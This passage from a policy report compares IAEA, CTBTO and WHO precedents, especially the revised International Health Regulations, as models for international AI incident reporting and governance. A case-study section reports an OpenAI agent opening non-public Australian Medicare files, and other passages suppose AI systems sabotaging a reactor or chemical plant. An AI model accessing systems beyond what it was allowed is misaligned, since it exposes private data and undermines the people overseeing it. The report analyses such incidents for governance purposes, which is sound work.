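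Binding measures can be agreed as quickly as advisory ones. Governments concluded the Early Notification Convention, which is binding, in less time than they took to approve the first security plan. The quick measures all left the important decisions with each state. A government could join the notification system and still judge for itself which accidents to report, and it could support the security plan without inviting any missions.

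Both responses also built on earlier work. The 1986 negotiators had guidelines written in the years after Three Mile Island, and the 2002 plan drew on training and advisory missions that were already running. Even the slow process of amending the physical protection convention had begun before the attacks. A shock seems to lead governments to adopt proposals that officials already have ready, which would be a good reason to draft rules on reporting AI incidents before a serious one occurs.

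All of these cases concerned nuclear material or nuclear plants, so they don't show what happens when a shock comes from outside a body's field. If an AI system helped to sabotage a reactor, the IAEA could probably issue advice within months and ask donors to pay for it. If the disaster had no nuclear element, these precedents would give the agency no reason to act, and governments would still have to settle whether it legally could. They might also have trouble agreeing that a disaster had happened. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore research school, points out that a nuclear meltdown is more tangible than the misuse of AI, which could come from any ordinary office. Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident, but no comparable network of instruments exists to detect a dangerous AI model.

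## How nuclear test monitoring data came to serve tsunami warning

States designed the CTBTO's worldwide network of instruments to detect nuclear explosions, but it would also pick up a radioactive release like Chernobyl's. Since 2005 the CTBTO has also sent some of the network's data to tsunami warning centres. Although this change cost little and imposed no duties on any state, members argued about sharing data for years before a disaster pushed them to agree.

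### From the stations to Vienna

The International Monitoring System (IMS) uses four technologies. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound too low for people to hear. These three can locate an explosion but cannot reliably show that it was nuclear. For that, radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and half of them will also measure xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of the network at the end of that year:

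| Station type | Planned | Certified | Data approved for tsunami warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | Yes |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Yes |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | No |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | No |

Data flow to the International Data Centre in Vienna around the clock, although the auxiliary seismic stations normally send theirs only on request. Time stamps and digital signatures let staff check that nobody has tampered with the data. Computers look for signals at each station and then work out which signals from different stations came from the same event. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre* page, member states then receive a series of increasingly reliable reports:

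1. One hour after an event, an automatic list based on primary seismic and hydroacoustic data.
2. After four hours, a second list that adds auxiliary seismic and infrasound data.
3. After six hours, a third list with any data that arrived later.
4. Within two days, a bulletin that human analysts have reviewed.

Radionuclide results take longer, because the wind may take days or weeks to carry particles to a station. Staff then use weather data to trace the air back to the area it may have come from.

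Every signatory has a right to all the raw data and the bulletins. Many have set up a national data centre, often at an earthquake institute, and the CTBTO gives poorer members software, equipment and training to use the data.

### Earthquakes under the sea

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send waves through rock, so a network that detects one will detect the other. The IMS is especially good at locating earthquakes at sea because it has stations in remote regions where no other suitable instruments exist. Many of its seismic stations are arrays of several sensors, which locate a source more accurately than a single sensor can. An earthquake that shakes the sea floor also produces sound in the water, which hydrophones can detect.

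Seismic waves travel several kilometres a second, while a tsunami crosses the deep ocean at roughly the speed of an airliner. A warning centre has to issue its warning after the seismic waves arrive and before the tsunami does, which may leave only minutes on the nearest coast. The first automatic list of events from the CTBTO in Vienna would often come too late, so the CTBTO forwards the station data and the warning centres do their own calculations.

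The CTBTO's own figure, on its *Tsunami Early Warning* page, is a gain of up to three minutes compared with some other sources. Three minutes would matter little to a country on the far side of an ocean, but people on a beach near the earthquake could use them to reach higher ground.

### What the rules prevented in 2004

The earthquake off Sumatra on 26 December 2004 caused a tsunami that killed more than 230,000 people. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* reports that 78 IMS stations detected the earthquake. Signatories that subscribed to the data, including Indonesia and Thailand, received it in near-real time. India, one of the worst-hit countries, could not receive any because it had not signed the treaty.

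The Commission had no permission to send current data to international warning organisations. The treaty requires the secretariat to make all data available to states parties, and some members took this to exclude other recipients. The United States and others replied that the text did not forbid sharing data more widely. In 2002 members had allowed old seismic data to go to the International Seismological Centre in Britain. Workshops had also discussed using infrasound to warn aircraft of volcanic eruptions, with little result.

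Looser rules would probably have saved few lives that day, because the Indian Ocean did not yet have a warning system to receive the data. The CTBTO (2005) reported in its newsletter that the secretariat's bulletin for 26 December listed about ten times the usual number of events, mostly aftershocks, and that the next few bulletins came out late.

### From a trial to a standing service

On 4 March 2005, less than ten weeks after the tsunami, the Preparatory Commission approved a trial. The decision (CTBTO, 2005) allowed the secretariat to test data with national authorities and UNESCO-recognised warning organisations at their request, and required it to examine the legal framework, cost and confidentiality. Members recorded that the contribution to tsunami warning "must not divert or change the task" of building and testing the verification system.

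The Arms Control Association describes several grounds for hesitation:

- **Confidentiality.** Some members feared that the arrangement would weaken the protection of monitoring data. China and Israel had taken a cautious line on this before, but neither opposed the trial. Signatories insisted on a humanitarian purpose and a clear definition of who would receive the data.
- **Mission creep.** Some members worried that the CTBTO would turn into a natural disaster warning service before its treaty was even in force.
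- **Leverage over the United States.** Brazil and Argentina argued that the United States, whose Senate had voted against ratification in 1999, would get continuous data without joining the treaty.
- **Money.** Raw data from some stations would cost at least $250,000 a year. That was small beside a budget of $105 million, but Washington was planning to pay about $4 million less than its share.

These objections were more about precedent and bargaining power than any secret that seismic data might reveal. Most signatories rejected the argument about the United States, and one Western diplomat called tsunami warning "the wrong issue to play politics with".

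The secretariat began sending data to centres in Tokyo and Hawaii, which confirmed that it helped them identify dangerous earthquakes and issue faster warnings. A technical working group recommended a permanent arrangement in September 2006, and the Commission approved it that November, according to the CTBTO (2006). At the same session, members discussed the nuclear test that North Korea had announced a month earlier, so the organisation's original job was still needed. The Executive Secretary, Tibor Tóth, had a further reason to welcome the decision. He wrote in the CTBTO (2007) newsletter that members needed to show the wider scientific community that the network was worth their investment.

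Formal agreements with individual centres followed slowly. AFP's *Nuclear test ban data to help in tsunami warning* (June 2008) reported that the CTBTO would soon conclude agreements with organisations in seven countries. UNESCO and the CTBTO signed an agreement of their own in 2010. Peru's agreement of December 2025 brought the total to 23 centres in 22 countries. All 22 have signed the test-ban treaty, and India still has no agreement.

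### Radioactive data after Fukushima

Warning centres in the Pacific used IMS data after the earthquake off Japan on 11 March 2011. When the Fukushima reactors began to release radioactive material, however, the CTBTO's members had not agreed to share data for that kind of emergency, just as they had not for tsunamis in 2004. Their agreement now covered seismic and hydroacoustic data for tsunamis, but not radionuclide data for nuclear accidents. Butler reported in *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out* that the CTBTO could send the measurements to governments every day but could not publish them.

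Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish scientist who had worked for the organisation, told Butler that "certain member states", which he did not name, wanted all the data classified. The French campaign group CRIIRAD named France as one of them in *PROTEST AND INDIGNATION*. This is an opponent's accusation, not an official record of France's position.

The IAEA and WHO asked for the data on 17 March, and the CTBTO began sharing them soon afterwards. Austria decided after a very short discussion to publish what it had received, and Germany and the Philippines also published the data, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Nuclear knowledge* (2013). Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official responsible for disarmament, thought secrecy was necessary when governments suspected a nuclear test, but that informing the public mattered far more in a nuclear disaster.

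Publishing the data let outsiders check the operator's account. In the CTBTO (2011) newsletter, Gerhard Wotawa of Austria's weather service described how his institute estimated the releases from readings at stations in Japan and California. The Californian readings made sense only if large releases had begun by 12 March, much earlier than the plant's operators had first reported. He also wrote that publishing the data caused no panic.

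For tsunamis, members agreed on common rules and the secretariat followed them, but after Fukushima a few governments decided for themselves, and members later changed the common rules to match. Once 120 governments had the same data, a minority that preferred secrecy could do little to enforce it. Since 2012 the CTBTO has been a full member of the committee that coordinates international organisations in nuclear emergencies. It supplies the committee with air measurements, including confirmation when its stations detect nothing.

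### Access for scientists

Scientists can use the data free of charge, but on strict terms. According to the CTBTO's *vDec* page, on its virtual Data Exploitation Centre, an organisation must propose a specific project and sign a confidentiality contract. No more than three people can request data under each contract. They may publish their findings but may not publish or share the raw data. At the end of 2025, 28 contracts were active, with 60 users in 13 countries, on subjects such as marine life and climate change. That is few users for a network that has cost states so much, and the paperwork is probably part of the reason.

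### Why this extension was easy

The tsunami decision gave the Commission's mandate a new use but no new powers. The stations were already recording earthquakes, and no state had to declare anything, admit an inspector or change its laws. Each country still decides when to alert its own public, and UNESCO decides which warning centres qualify, so the Commission did not take on responsibility for warnings.

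Even so, members took nearly two years after the disaster to give standing approval for sharing earthquake readings. They would need far longer to agree to share anything their companies regard as a trade secret.

Using the data for tsunami warning also brought no secure funding for the stations that supply it. Host countries must pay for their own auxiliary seismic stations, which the CTBTO reports is a serious problem for some developing countries. Two stations in Indonesia, the country nearest to the 2004 earthquake, came back into operation only in 2025, and others there still needed work. The CTBTO's members have frozen its budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms.

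### Machine learning in Vienna

The CTBTO uses AI mainly to sort signals. A program called NET-VISA uses Bayesian statistics to estimate which set of events would best explain the signals recorded by all the stations. In 2025 the technical working group approved its results to replace those of an older program as the starting point for human analysts, who still review the events before the final bulletin goes out. Ndzana Ndzana (2025), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for confidence building and treaty verification*, argues that wider use of AI could reduce false alarms and make states trust the system more, though his conference abstract reports no tests.

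In all of this, the CTBTO uses AI as a tool, which does not change its mandate. Its experience of checking a machine-learning program before relying on it could still be useful to other inspectorates.

### What the CTBTO could offer AI governance

The CTBTO knows how to run a data centre that rival governments trust. Its staff watch incoming data at all hours, deal with broken links and send the same evidence to every member at the same time. In 2025 its communications network was available 96.6 per cent of the time, missing its target of 99.5 per cent mostly because of power cuts and maintenance at some sites. An international channel for AI incidents would similarly need a staffed centre, signed messages and contact points in every country.

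The CTBTO has no sensor that can detect computation, because training a model does not shake the ground or release xenon. A large data centre makes some low-frequency noise, but this would probably fade long before it reached an infrasound station, and the noise would not show whether the chips were training a model or hosting websites.

Waves from a nuclear explosion cross borders, so the CTBTO's network can detect a test in a country that refuses to cooperate. In February 2013, 96 stations detected a test by North Korea, which has not signed the treaty. The evidence of an AI training run stays inside the building, in the chips, the power meter and the operator's records. Sensors for AI would therefore have to sit on the operator's premises with the host government's consent. The decision to share data for tsunami warning avoided creating a new duty of this kind.

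Equal access to the data would also be harder to defend. Few governments mind if every signatory sees seismic data from their territory, but detailed readings from an AI company's data centre could reveal to competitors how much compute it uses and when it trains a new model. An AI body could keep the readings confidential, as the IAEA does with declarations, and share only its conclusions. Smaller states would then have to trust the body's analysts, whereas CTBTO members can check the raw data themselves.

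The CTBTO could reasonably advise an AI body on these choices or train its operators. It would be a poor host because its budget is frozen, much of its equipment is ageing, and its members required in 2005 that new work not distract it from the test ban.

The closest AI equivalent of the tsunami decision would start with organisations that already hold relevant data. British and American government institutes, for example, have results from their tests of frontier models. They could agree to send a defined part of these results to recognised centres in other countries when a model shows a dangerous ability. This would require no new inspections, but it would probably need the developers' permission, since the testing is voluntary.

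## How WHO's health rules came to cover all hazards

The CTBTO's members found a new use for data they already had, but WHO's members went further in 2005 by changing what governments must report to one another. The old International Health Regulations (IHR) required states to report cases of three named diseases, while the revised IHR require them to report any event that could become an international health emergency, even if the cause is a chemical spill or a release of radiation. WHO's members made this change without amending its constitution, which makes the IHR the most encouraging precedent for anyone who wants an existing body to take on AI.

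### A list that kept shrinking

The World Health Assembly adopted the first version of the rules in 1951 as the International Sanitary Regulations. They covered six diseases: plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. In 1969 the Assembly dropped typhus and relapsing fever and renamed the rules the International Health Regulations. It removed smallpox in 1981, after the disease was eradicated, which left three.

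Diseases were on the list more for historical reasons than because of how dangerous they were. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, trace the list to nineteenth-century conventions in which European states tried to keep out diseases they considered foreign. Tuberculosis, which was common in Europe, was never on it. Nor were AIDS and Ebola, so governments had no duty under the IHR to report the first cases of either.

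Outbreaks of plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire in 1995 persuaded the Assembly to order a revision, but the work went slowly. A new respiratory disease, SARS, appeared in southern China in late 2002. It spread to more than two dozen countries within months and killed nearly 800 people. Because it was new, it was not on the list, so China had no duty under the IHR to report it. WHO got much of its information from unofficial sources.

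WHO had been revising the rules for eight years when SARS brought the political support the revision had lacked. *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007), by WHO officials and Emory University researchers, adds that bird flu, then spreading in Asia, kept up the pressure for change. The Assembly adopted the new text unanimously on 23 May 2005, and it took effect on 15 June 2007.

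| | 1969 rules | 2005 rules |
|---|---|---|
| What states report | Cases of listed diseases: four at first, three from 1981 | Any event that may become an international health emergency |
| Where WHO gets its information | Official notifications | Also the press, scientists and others, subject to checks with the state |
| Declaring an emergency | No procedure | The Director-General decides after hearing experts |
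| What states must prepare | Mainly ports and airports | Detection and response throughout the country |

The key change is in the definitions. The 2005 text defines a disease as an illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that could do people significant harm. The rules therefore cover contaminated food, toxic chemicals and radioactive material as well as infections. Lawyers call this an all-hazards approach. A draft that WHO circulated during the negotiations similarly asked states to assess events "irrespective of etiology", or cause.

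### Why silence counts as consent

The 2005 revision needed no ratification, because the Assembly adopted it under its power to make regulations that bind members unless they opt out. States had 18 months to reject the text or enter reservations, and no WHO member rejected it.

The drafters of the 1951 rules wanted this procedure because medicine and transport were changing quickly, and they hoped to avoid what they called the "cumbrous procedure" of conferences and ratifications. Critics of AI treaties usually make the same complaint. But the procedure covers only five subjects, and the relevant one here is measures to prevent the international spread of disease.

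Phelan and Gostin argue that members have come to read this subject broadly. In 2005 members took it to include a public health response to an outbreak, and in 2024 fair access to vaccines and medicines. Both were close to the process, since Gostin sat on the expert committee that reviewed the 2024 proposals and Phelan advised governments during the negotiations. Their reading is still persuasive for 2005, because members adopted the text unanimously and none rejected it before the deadline. That is much stronger evidence of agreement than WHO had for its disputed question about nuclear weapons. Even on the broad reading, the regulations have to concern disease.

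### How an alert works

The procedure has five steps:

1. **Assessment.** Local health services pass reports of unusual illness or death upwards. National authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours.
2. **Notification.** If the event may amount to an international emergency, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, through an office that is reachable at all times.
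3. **Unofficial reports.** WHO can also act on reports from journalists, doctors or scientists. It asks the state concerned to confirm them, and the state must send an initial reply and the information it has within 24 hours.
4. **Expert advice.** The Director-General consults the state and calls an emergency committee of outside experts, usually including one whom the affected state has nominated. The state may put its case to the committee but cannot delay the meeting.
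5. **Declaration.** The Director-General decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, and recommends measures. These lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

States assess events with the decision instrument, a flow chart in Annex 2 of the IHR. As WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* shows, there are three ways into it. In the 2005 version, a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza must always be reported. An outbreak of certain other diseases, such as cholera or Ebola, must always go through the flow chart. So must any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause nobody knows. The flow chart asks four questions:

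- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual, or did nobody expect it?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that governments will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes, according to *Risk assessment*, a guide from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

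The two-of-four rule lets states report an event before they understand it. But words like "serious" and "unusual" are vague enough that states can disagree about them, in good faith or bad. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, concluded that more prescriptive criteria and training for the officials who apply them could improve reporting.

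WHO also has some leverage over a government that says nothing. If the state refuses an offer of help and the risk is great enough, WHO can tell other states what it knows. Under the 2005 text it "may" do this, and since the 2024 amendments it "should".

### The record since 2009

Eleven international outbreaks tested the new rules between 2009 and 2024, and WHO declared eight emergencies: one each for H1N1 influenza, polio, Zika and COVID-19, and two each for Ebola and mpox. Reviews after the H1N1 pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic both found that states needed to follow the existing rules more than they needed new ones. WHO could also be slow to act. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August.

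WHO first heard of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan through unofficial sources, not through a notification from China. When China confirmed the outbreak, it described the virus as "SARS-like", which Phelan and Gostin say wrongly suggested that it did not pass easily between people. The power to use unofficial reports, which WHO had gained in 2005, therefore worked, but it could not ensure that China's account was accurate.

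The Director-General declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little. On 11 March he called the outbreak a pandemic. News organisations reported this as a formal declaration, although the IHR gave him no power to make one. In 2021 an independent panel, set up at the request of WHO's members, concluded that the IHR served "to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

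The worst damage was to the bargain behind the rules. States promise to report outbreaks quickly, and in return other states promise not to impose unnecessary restrictions on travel and trade. South Africa kept its side in November 2021 by promptly reporting the Omicron variant, but other countries responded with travel bans. Phelan and Gostin write that successive emergencies had weakened the bargain and that COVID-19 almost entirely destroyed it.

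These cases are not a fair sample of how states behave, because outbreaks that spread around the world get far more attention than those a government reported early and stopped soon. They do show that a duty to report is hard to sustain when honest reporting harms a government more than delay does. AI developers would face a similar problem, because a company that reports a dangerous failure may lose customers or access to a foreign market, while a competitor that keeps quiet loses nothing.

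### The 2024 amendments

The United States began the latest round of changes in January 2022 by proposing a package of amendments. Other states added their own, and negotiators eventually had more than 300 proposals to consider. The Assembly adopted a much shorter list by consensus on 1 June 2024.

The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for communicable diseases that spread widely and threaten to overwhelm health systems. States must use the decision instrument to assess any cluster of severe respiratory illness with an unknown or new cause. WHO must help countries get vaccines and other health products during an emergency, and a new mechanism will coordinate funding. A committee of all parties will discuss how states carry out the rules, but it cannot impose penalties. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger check on compliance,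 but many governments resisted it to protect their sovereignty.

An American proposal adopted in 2022 cut the time for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to 10. The American delegation spoke in favour of the 2024 amendments when the Assembly adopted them, but the United States rejected them within the 10-month period, in July 2025. By then it had a new president, who had already given notice that the country would leave WHO.

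Ten other states also rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Seven of the eleven governments said they needed their parliaments' approval first and may withdraw their rejections once they have it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States objected mainly for political reasons. The amendments took effect for most other states on 19 September 2025.

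The eleven states remain bound by the earlier text, which is an advantage of amending existing rules instead of writing new ones. But the United States, Germany and Brazil have not accepted the "pandemic emergency" level of alert that the Director-General can now declare. An opt-out rule saves time when governments have no strong objection. For rules on AI, though, the government most likely to object would probably be the one whose companies mattered most.

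### The Pandemic Agreement

The Assembly dealt with some of the most disputed subjects in a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which it adopted in May 2025. Negotiators had considered using the opt-out procedure for this too, but the agreement is an ordinary treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. It covers pandemic prevention, technology transfer and vaccine supply, and relies on the IHR to determine whether an emergency exists.

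The agreement could not open for signature immediately because members had not settled how countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens would benefit from the resulting vaccines and drugs. They left that question to an annex, which governments were still negotiating in early 2026. The Assembly has to adopt the annex before any state can sign, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. WHO's members accepted the slower route for questions involving money and companies' technology, which an AI agreement would also raise.

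### Four questions about a Medicare file

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the government received a report on 10 September.

The IHR did not apply, although the files belonged to a health scheme. The regulations define an event as a case of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, and opening a file is neither. The four questions can still test what a similar rule for AI would cover. The table shows the answers under the IHR, then under a possible AI rule that replaces "public health impact" with "harm".

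| Question | As a health event | As an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | No, nobody fell ill | Unclear; it depends on what the files contained and whether anyone copied them |
| Is it unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes, though less so as such cases become common |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | No | Probably, because the same system can reach computers in other countries |
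| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | No | Not from this case alone |
| Result | One yes: no notification | Two probable yeses: notification |

The adapted version would have required a report, but only just. If officials had decided that this agent was a one-off and that the fault could not recur elsewhere, the third answer would have been no, and no report would have been required. The company would know far more than the officials about whether the fault could recur.

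The time limits are a bigger problem than the questions, because they start only when a government begins its assessment. If Australia had begun on 10 September, it would have had until 12 September to finish and until 13 September to notify an international body. By then 87 days would have passed since the agent opened the files, nearly all of them before the government knew anything.

For disease, the IHR deal with this by requiring states to build a system for clinics to report unusual cases to the authorities at once. The AI equivalent would be a national law requiring developers to report. If the same 72 hours had started when the company found out in August, they would have ended by 3 September at the latest, a week before the government received the report.

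It is also unclear which state should have notified WHO. The IHR place the duty on the state where the event occurs, which points to Australia, but the people best able to explain what the agent did worked for an American company. The IHR require states to tell WHO about risks outside their own territory only when infected people, contaminated goods or disease-carrying animals cross borders. An AI rule would also need to require the developer's government to report.

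### What the IHR already cover

If someone used an AI model to design a virus and released it, the IHR would apply from the first cluster of patients. The illness would be serious and unexpected, so the government would have to notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, even if it did not know that AI or a crime was involved. It would then have to keep sending WHO the public health information it had, including the source of the risk where possible.

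AI's part in the outbreak might be discovered this way, but the IHR would not help much with the investigation, because their definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures. Police and the developer would handle the records of what the attacker asked the model. The IHR also focus on containing outbreaks, and critics complained for years that the 2005 version did little to prevent them. The 2024 amendments added prevention to states' obligations, but this covers measures such as surveillance and access to health services, not tests of AI models.

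Other AI accidents could fall under the IHR in the same way. If an AI system opened the wrong valve at a chemical plant and a toxic cloud drifted across a border, the plant's host state would have to assess the release like any other. If the release were radioactive, WHO would have to inform the IAEA immediately. Since the 2024 amendments, WHO must also pass on notifications that concern the work of other international organisations, so if states founded an AI agency, it could receive the relevant ones.

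A harder case would be a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose of a common drug to people in ten countries. Poisoning is a medical condition, so it would count as disease under the rules whatever its origin. However, an international emergency requires disease to spread between countries, and these patients would not have infected one another. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the chatbot resembles contaminated food exported to all ten countries, but no Director-General has had to rule on that argument.

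### One kind of harm, many causes

WHO's members extended the IHR to illness from any cause, but the rules still covered only illness. This made the change manageable, because people who have caught a virus and people who have breathed in a chemical both go to doctors, who report to a health ministry that already deals with WHO.

AI presents the opposite problem, because the cause stays the same and the harm varies. A bank may notice a fraud, a network administrator an intrusion, and a hospital a wrong prescription. These people report to different ministries, if they report at all, and may not know that AI was involved. A doctor can report an illness before anyone has identified its cause, but an official cannot report an AI incident until someone has found that an AI system was behind it.

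The 2005 revision also brought in chemical and nuclear accidents, which need expertise that health ministries often lack, so WHO's members required it to work with other organisations. In practice, however, all eight emergencies that WHO declared up to 2024 were infectious diseases. WHO did not declare one for the Fukushima accident, though it was a potential emergency under the IHR, and the new pandemic emergency covers only communicable diseases. WHO has made so little use of its wider powers over illness that it would be optimistic to expect much from powers over harms unrelated to health.

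States could make the AI problem more like WHO's by starting with one kind of harm, such as unauthorised access to computers by AI agents. Security staff already look for intrusions, whatever their source, and could report one before tracing it to an AI system. The two-of-four rule would suit such a scheme better than a fixed list of known failures, which could go out of date as the 1969 list did. But the reports would come from computer security agencies, and there would be no particular reason for WHO to receive them.

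## WHO's work on AI in health

WHO has a much stronger claim to handle AI in medicine than AI incidents in general, and its members have been expanding its digital work for two decades. They asked for technical support with electronic health products in 2005 and returned to the subject in 2013, according to WHO's *Global strategy on digital health 2020–2025* (2024). In a 2018 resolution, the World Health Assembly told the secretariat to provide guidance, promote standards and help countries build their digital health systems. *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026), a report by WHO's Director-General, treats that resolution as the basis for the organisation's current work, including on AI.

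### From principles to model training

WHO published its first guidance on AI in June 2021. Twenty experts had agreed on six principles for governments, researchers, companies and health services: protect people's autonomy, promote well-being and safety, make systems transparent and explainable, make someone accountable, include everyone fairly, and keep AI responsive and sustainable. The principles are so general that a developer could claim to respect all six without changing its product.

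A second document, WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), is far more specific and deals with large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had by then approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks. Large multimodal models could be applied to tasks they were not trained for, so the guidance covers them from their training by a company to their use in a hospital.

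| Stage | Asked of companies and health services | Asked of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the model | Disclose the training data, assess privacy risks, pay data workers fairly, design for accuracy | Require predictability, safety and cybersecurity; encourage early registration of algorithms |
| Building a health service on it | Meet the duties that governments set | Name an agency to approve models for health use; demand proof of performance |
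| Using it with patients | Keep it out of unsuitable settings; warn of known errors | Require independent audits after release; train health workers |

The guidance also suggests that governments make it easier for injured patients to win compensation, for example by presuming that the model caused the harm.

WHO's guidance on AI in health is not binding, so a company that ignores it breaks no WHO rule. WHO leaves it to governments to make laws. Its later publications are also non-binding. In September 2026, for example, WHO (2026) announced a report on the ethics of AI-related health research, with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers.

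### Work with the ITU and WIPO

In 2018 WHO and the ITU set up a group of experts on AI for health. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, joined them in July 2023 to turn it into the Global Initiative on AI for Health. More than 500 experts have taken part, according to a report on the initiative's second meeting (ITU 2025). At that meeting, in Singapore in March 2025, members planned a template law on AI in health that governments could adapt, drawing on the laws of more than 60 jurisdictions.

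Another group at the meeting, working on ways to evaluate AI tools, decided to give governments methods for testing a tool's safety and cost-effectiveness. It said that certifying particular tools was not its job. Money was also short. Of the 151 participants, 111 joined online, and WHO was looking for funds to involve people other than experts who could pay their own way. The initiative held its third meeting in Hangzhou in September 2026.

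The three agencies launched joint guidelines in Geneva in 2026. Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* describes them as mainly advice for innovators on intellectual property, data and access to markets. Under the guidelines, developers should combine patents on their methods with trade secrecy for their datasets. They could also charge poorer health systems less, or license an algorithm to a local partner in a low-income region while keeping exclusive sales in rich countries. The guidelines are non-binding, and much of their content helps companies sell their products.

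It is hard to establish how far regulators use WHO's advice. The European Medicines Agency and the FDA have issued their own guiding principles. Regulators do meet under WHO's auspices. In South Korea in 2025, they called for oversight throughout a product's life and lighter rules for low-risk tools, according to Gaulin's *Global Regulators Set Next Steps for AI in Health*. A regulator refusing a product or rewriting its approval rules because of WHO's guidance would be better evidence of WHO's influence than such meetings.

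Some practical cooperation happens outside WHO. HealthAI, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, runs a network of national regulators that Zambia, the Philippines and Brazil recently joined. It is building a shared warning system for AI health tools that go wrong after they reach the market. The United States and China have not formally joined, though HealthAI's head told Health Policy Watch that both take part in its wider discussions.

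### The debate of 2026

WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region proposed adding the governance of health data and AI to the agenda of the February 2026 meeting of the Executive Board, a smaller body that prepares the Assembly's work. The Board's officers combined it with two related proposals, on precision medicine and on digital health systems. The Director-General asked the Board only to note his report and give guidance on a digital health strategy for 2028–2033.

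In its *EB158* statement, the European Union, on behalf of its 27 members, encouraged WHO to take "a more active role in leading harmonization efforts" with other standards organisations. It also called for frameworks, based on the 2021 principles, to assess AI algorithms. European companies and regulators would gain from common rules, particularly if those rules resembled the ones they already follow.

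African states were more concerned about who owns the data. Cameroon, speaking for the region, wanted strict ethical governance. According to Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over ‘Data Sovereignty’*, they feared that foreign companies would collect health data in poor countries, train models on them and sell the products back at a profit. Barbados said health data should be a "national asset" under local control. Common technical standards could worsen this problem, since data in a standard format are easier to export.

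Transform Health's *Reflections from the 158th WHO Executive Board meeting* reports that the campaign group and its partners had asked for commitments towards a global framework and a resolution on health data governance. The Board agreed only that the secretariat could continue its work on the strategy.

The full Assembly discussed the subject in May. Catharina Boehme, speaking for all six of WHO's regional directors, said that "harmonization must not mean homogenization", and that global standards should respect each country's laws and resources (Boehme (2026), in *Intervention by the SEARO Officer-in-Charge during Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*). The Maldives made a similar point for South-East Asia, according to PHM (2026), a daily record by the People's Health Movement, a campaign network that follows WHO meetings. Zambia wanted AI governance that was "globally harmonised but locally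 adaptable", and Ethiopia asked for practical guidance on testing, transparency and accountability.

A government that wants standards it can adapt as it likes is in effect asking for advice, though no delegate in PHM's record said outright that WHO should only advise. China was among the more ambitious, offering to help build a global framework for AI in the regulation of medicines. Neither China nor anyone else in the debate proposed a global framework for AI in general.

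The Assembly noted the report but took no further action on it. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026) counts 13 resolutions and more than 20 decisions, and lists precision medicine among their subjects but not AI. A resolution on the safety of medicines mentioned AI as a way to improve safety monitoring. The draft strategy is due to go to the Board in January 2027 and then to the next Assembly, so members could still give WHO a larger role.

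### A base for more, or a limit

People who want WHO to do more about AI can point to its knowledgeable staff, its two UN partners, and a 2018 mandate that required no amendment to its constitution. Governments also depend on WHO's digital infrastructure. According to Boehme, its network for verifying health records serves 1.8 billion people in 80 countries. WHO's 2024 guidance already covers model training, so in a sense WHO has begun to govern general-purpose AI without dispute.

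The lack of objections to WHO's guidance proves little, however, because governments have no reason to object to advice they can ignore. If WHO tried to make the same recommendations binding, governments that had accepted them for years might well oppose them.

The opposite reading is that WHO has authority over AI only where it concerns health. That authority probably covers software that reads X-rays, but most of a general-purpose model's training has nothing to do with medicine. The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which limited WHO to its own field, supports this reading.

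This second reading fits WHO's conduct better. In its 2024 guidance, WHO urges governments to build "new institutional structures and rules" for international governance, and to cooperate more closely across the UN system on AI's wider uses in society and the economy. It does not ask them to give WHO that job. WHO's expertise is also narrower than its long publications suggest. Its staff know health data, hospitals and medical regulators, but have no experience of checking how a company trained a model.

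### A general chatbot that gives medical advice

Advice to patients is clearly within WHO's field, whoever built the chatbot that gives it. The 2024 guidance warns that a model may give patients false or incomplete information, manipulate them, or lead them to seek care outside the health system. *World Health Assembly, 18–23 May 2026 (7) HIFA briefing for WHA 79* (Daniel, 2026) reports that in May 2026 WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, led a discussion of medical disinformation as more people turn to AI with medical questions.
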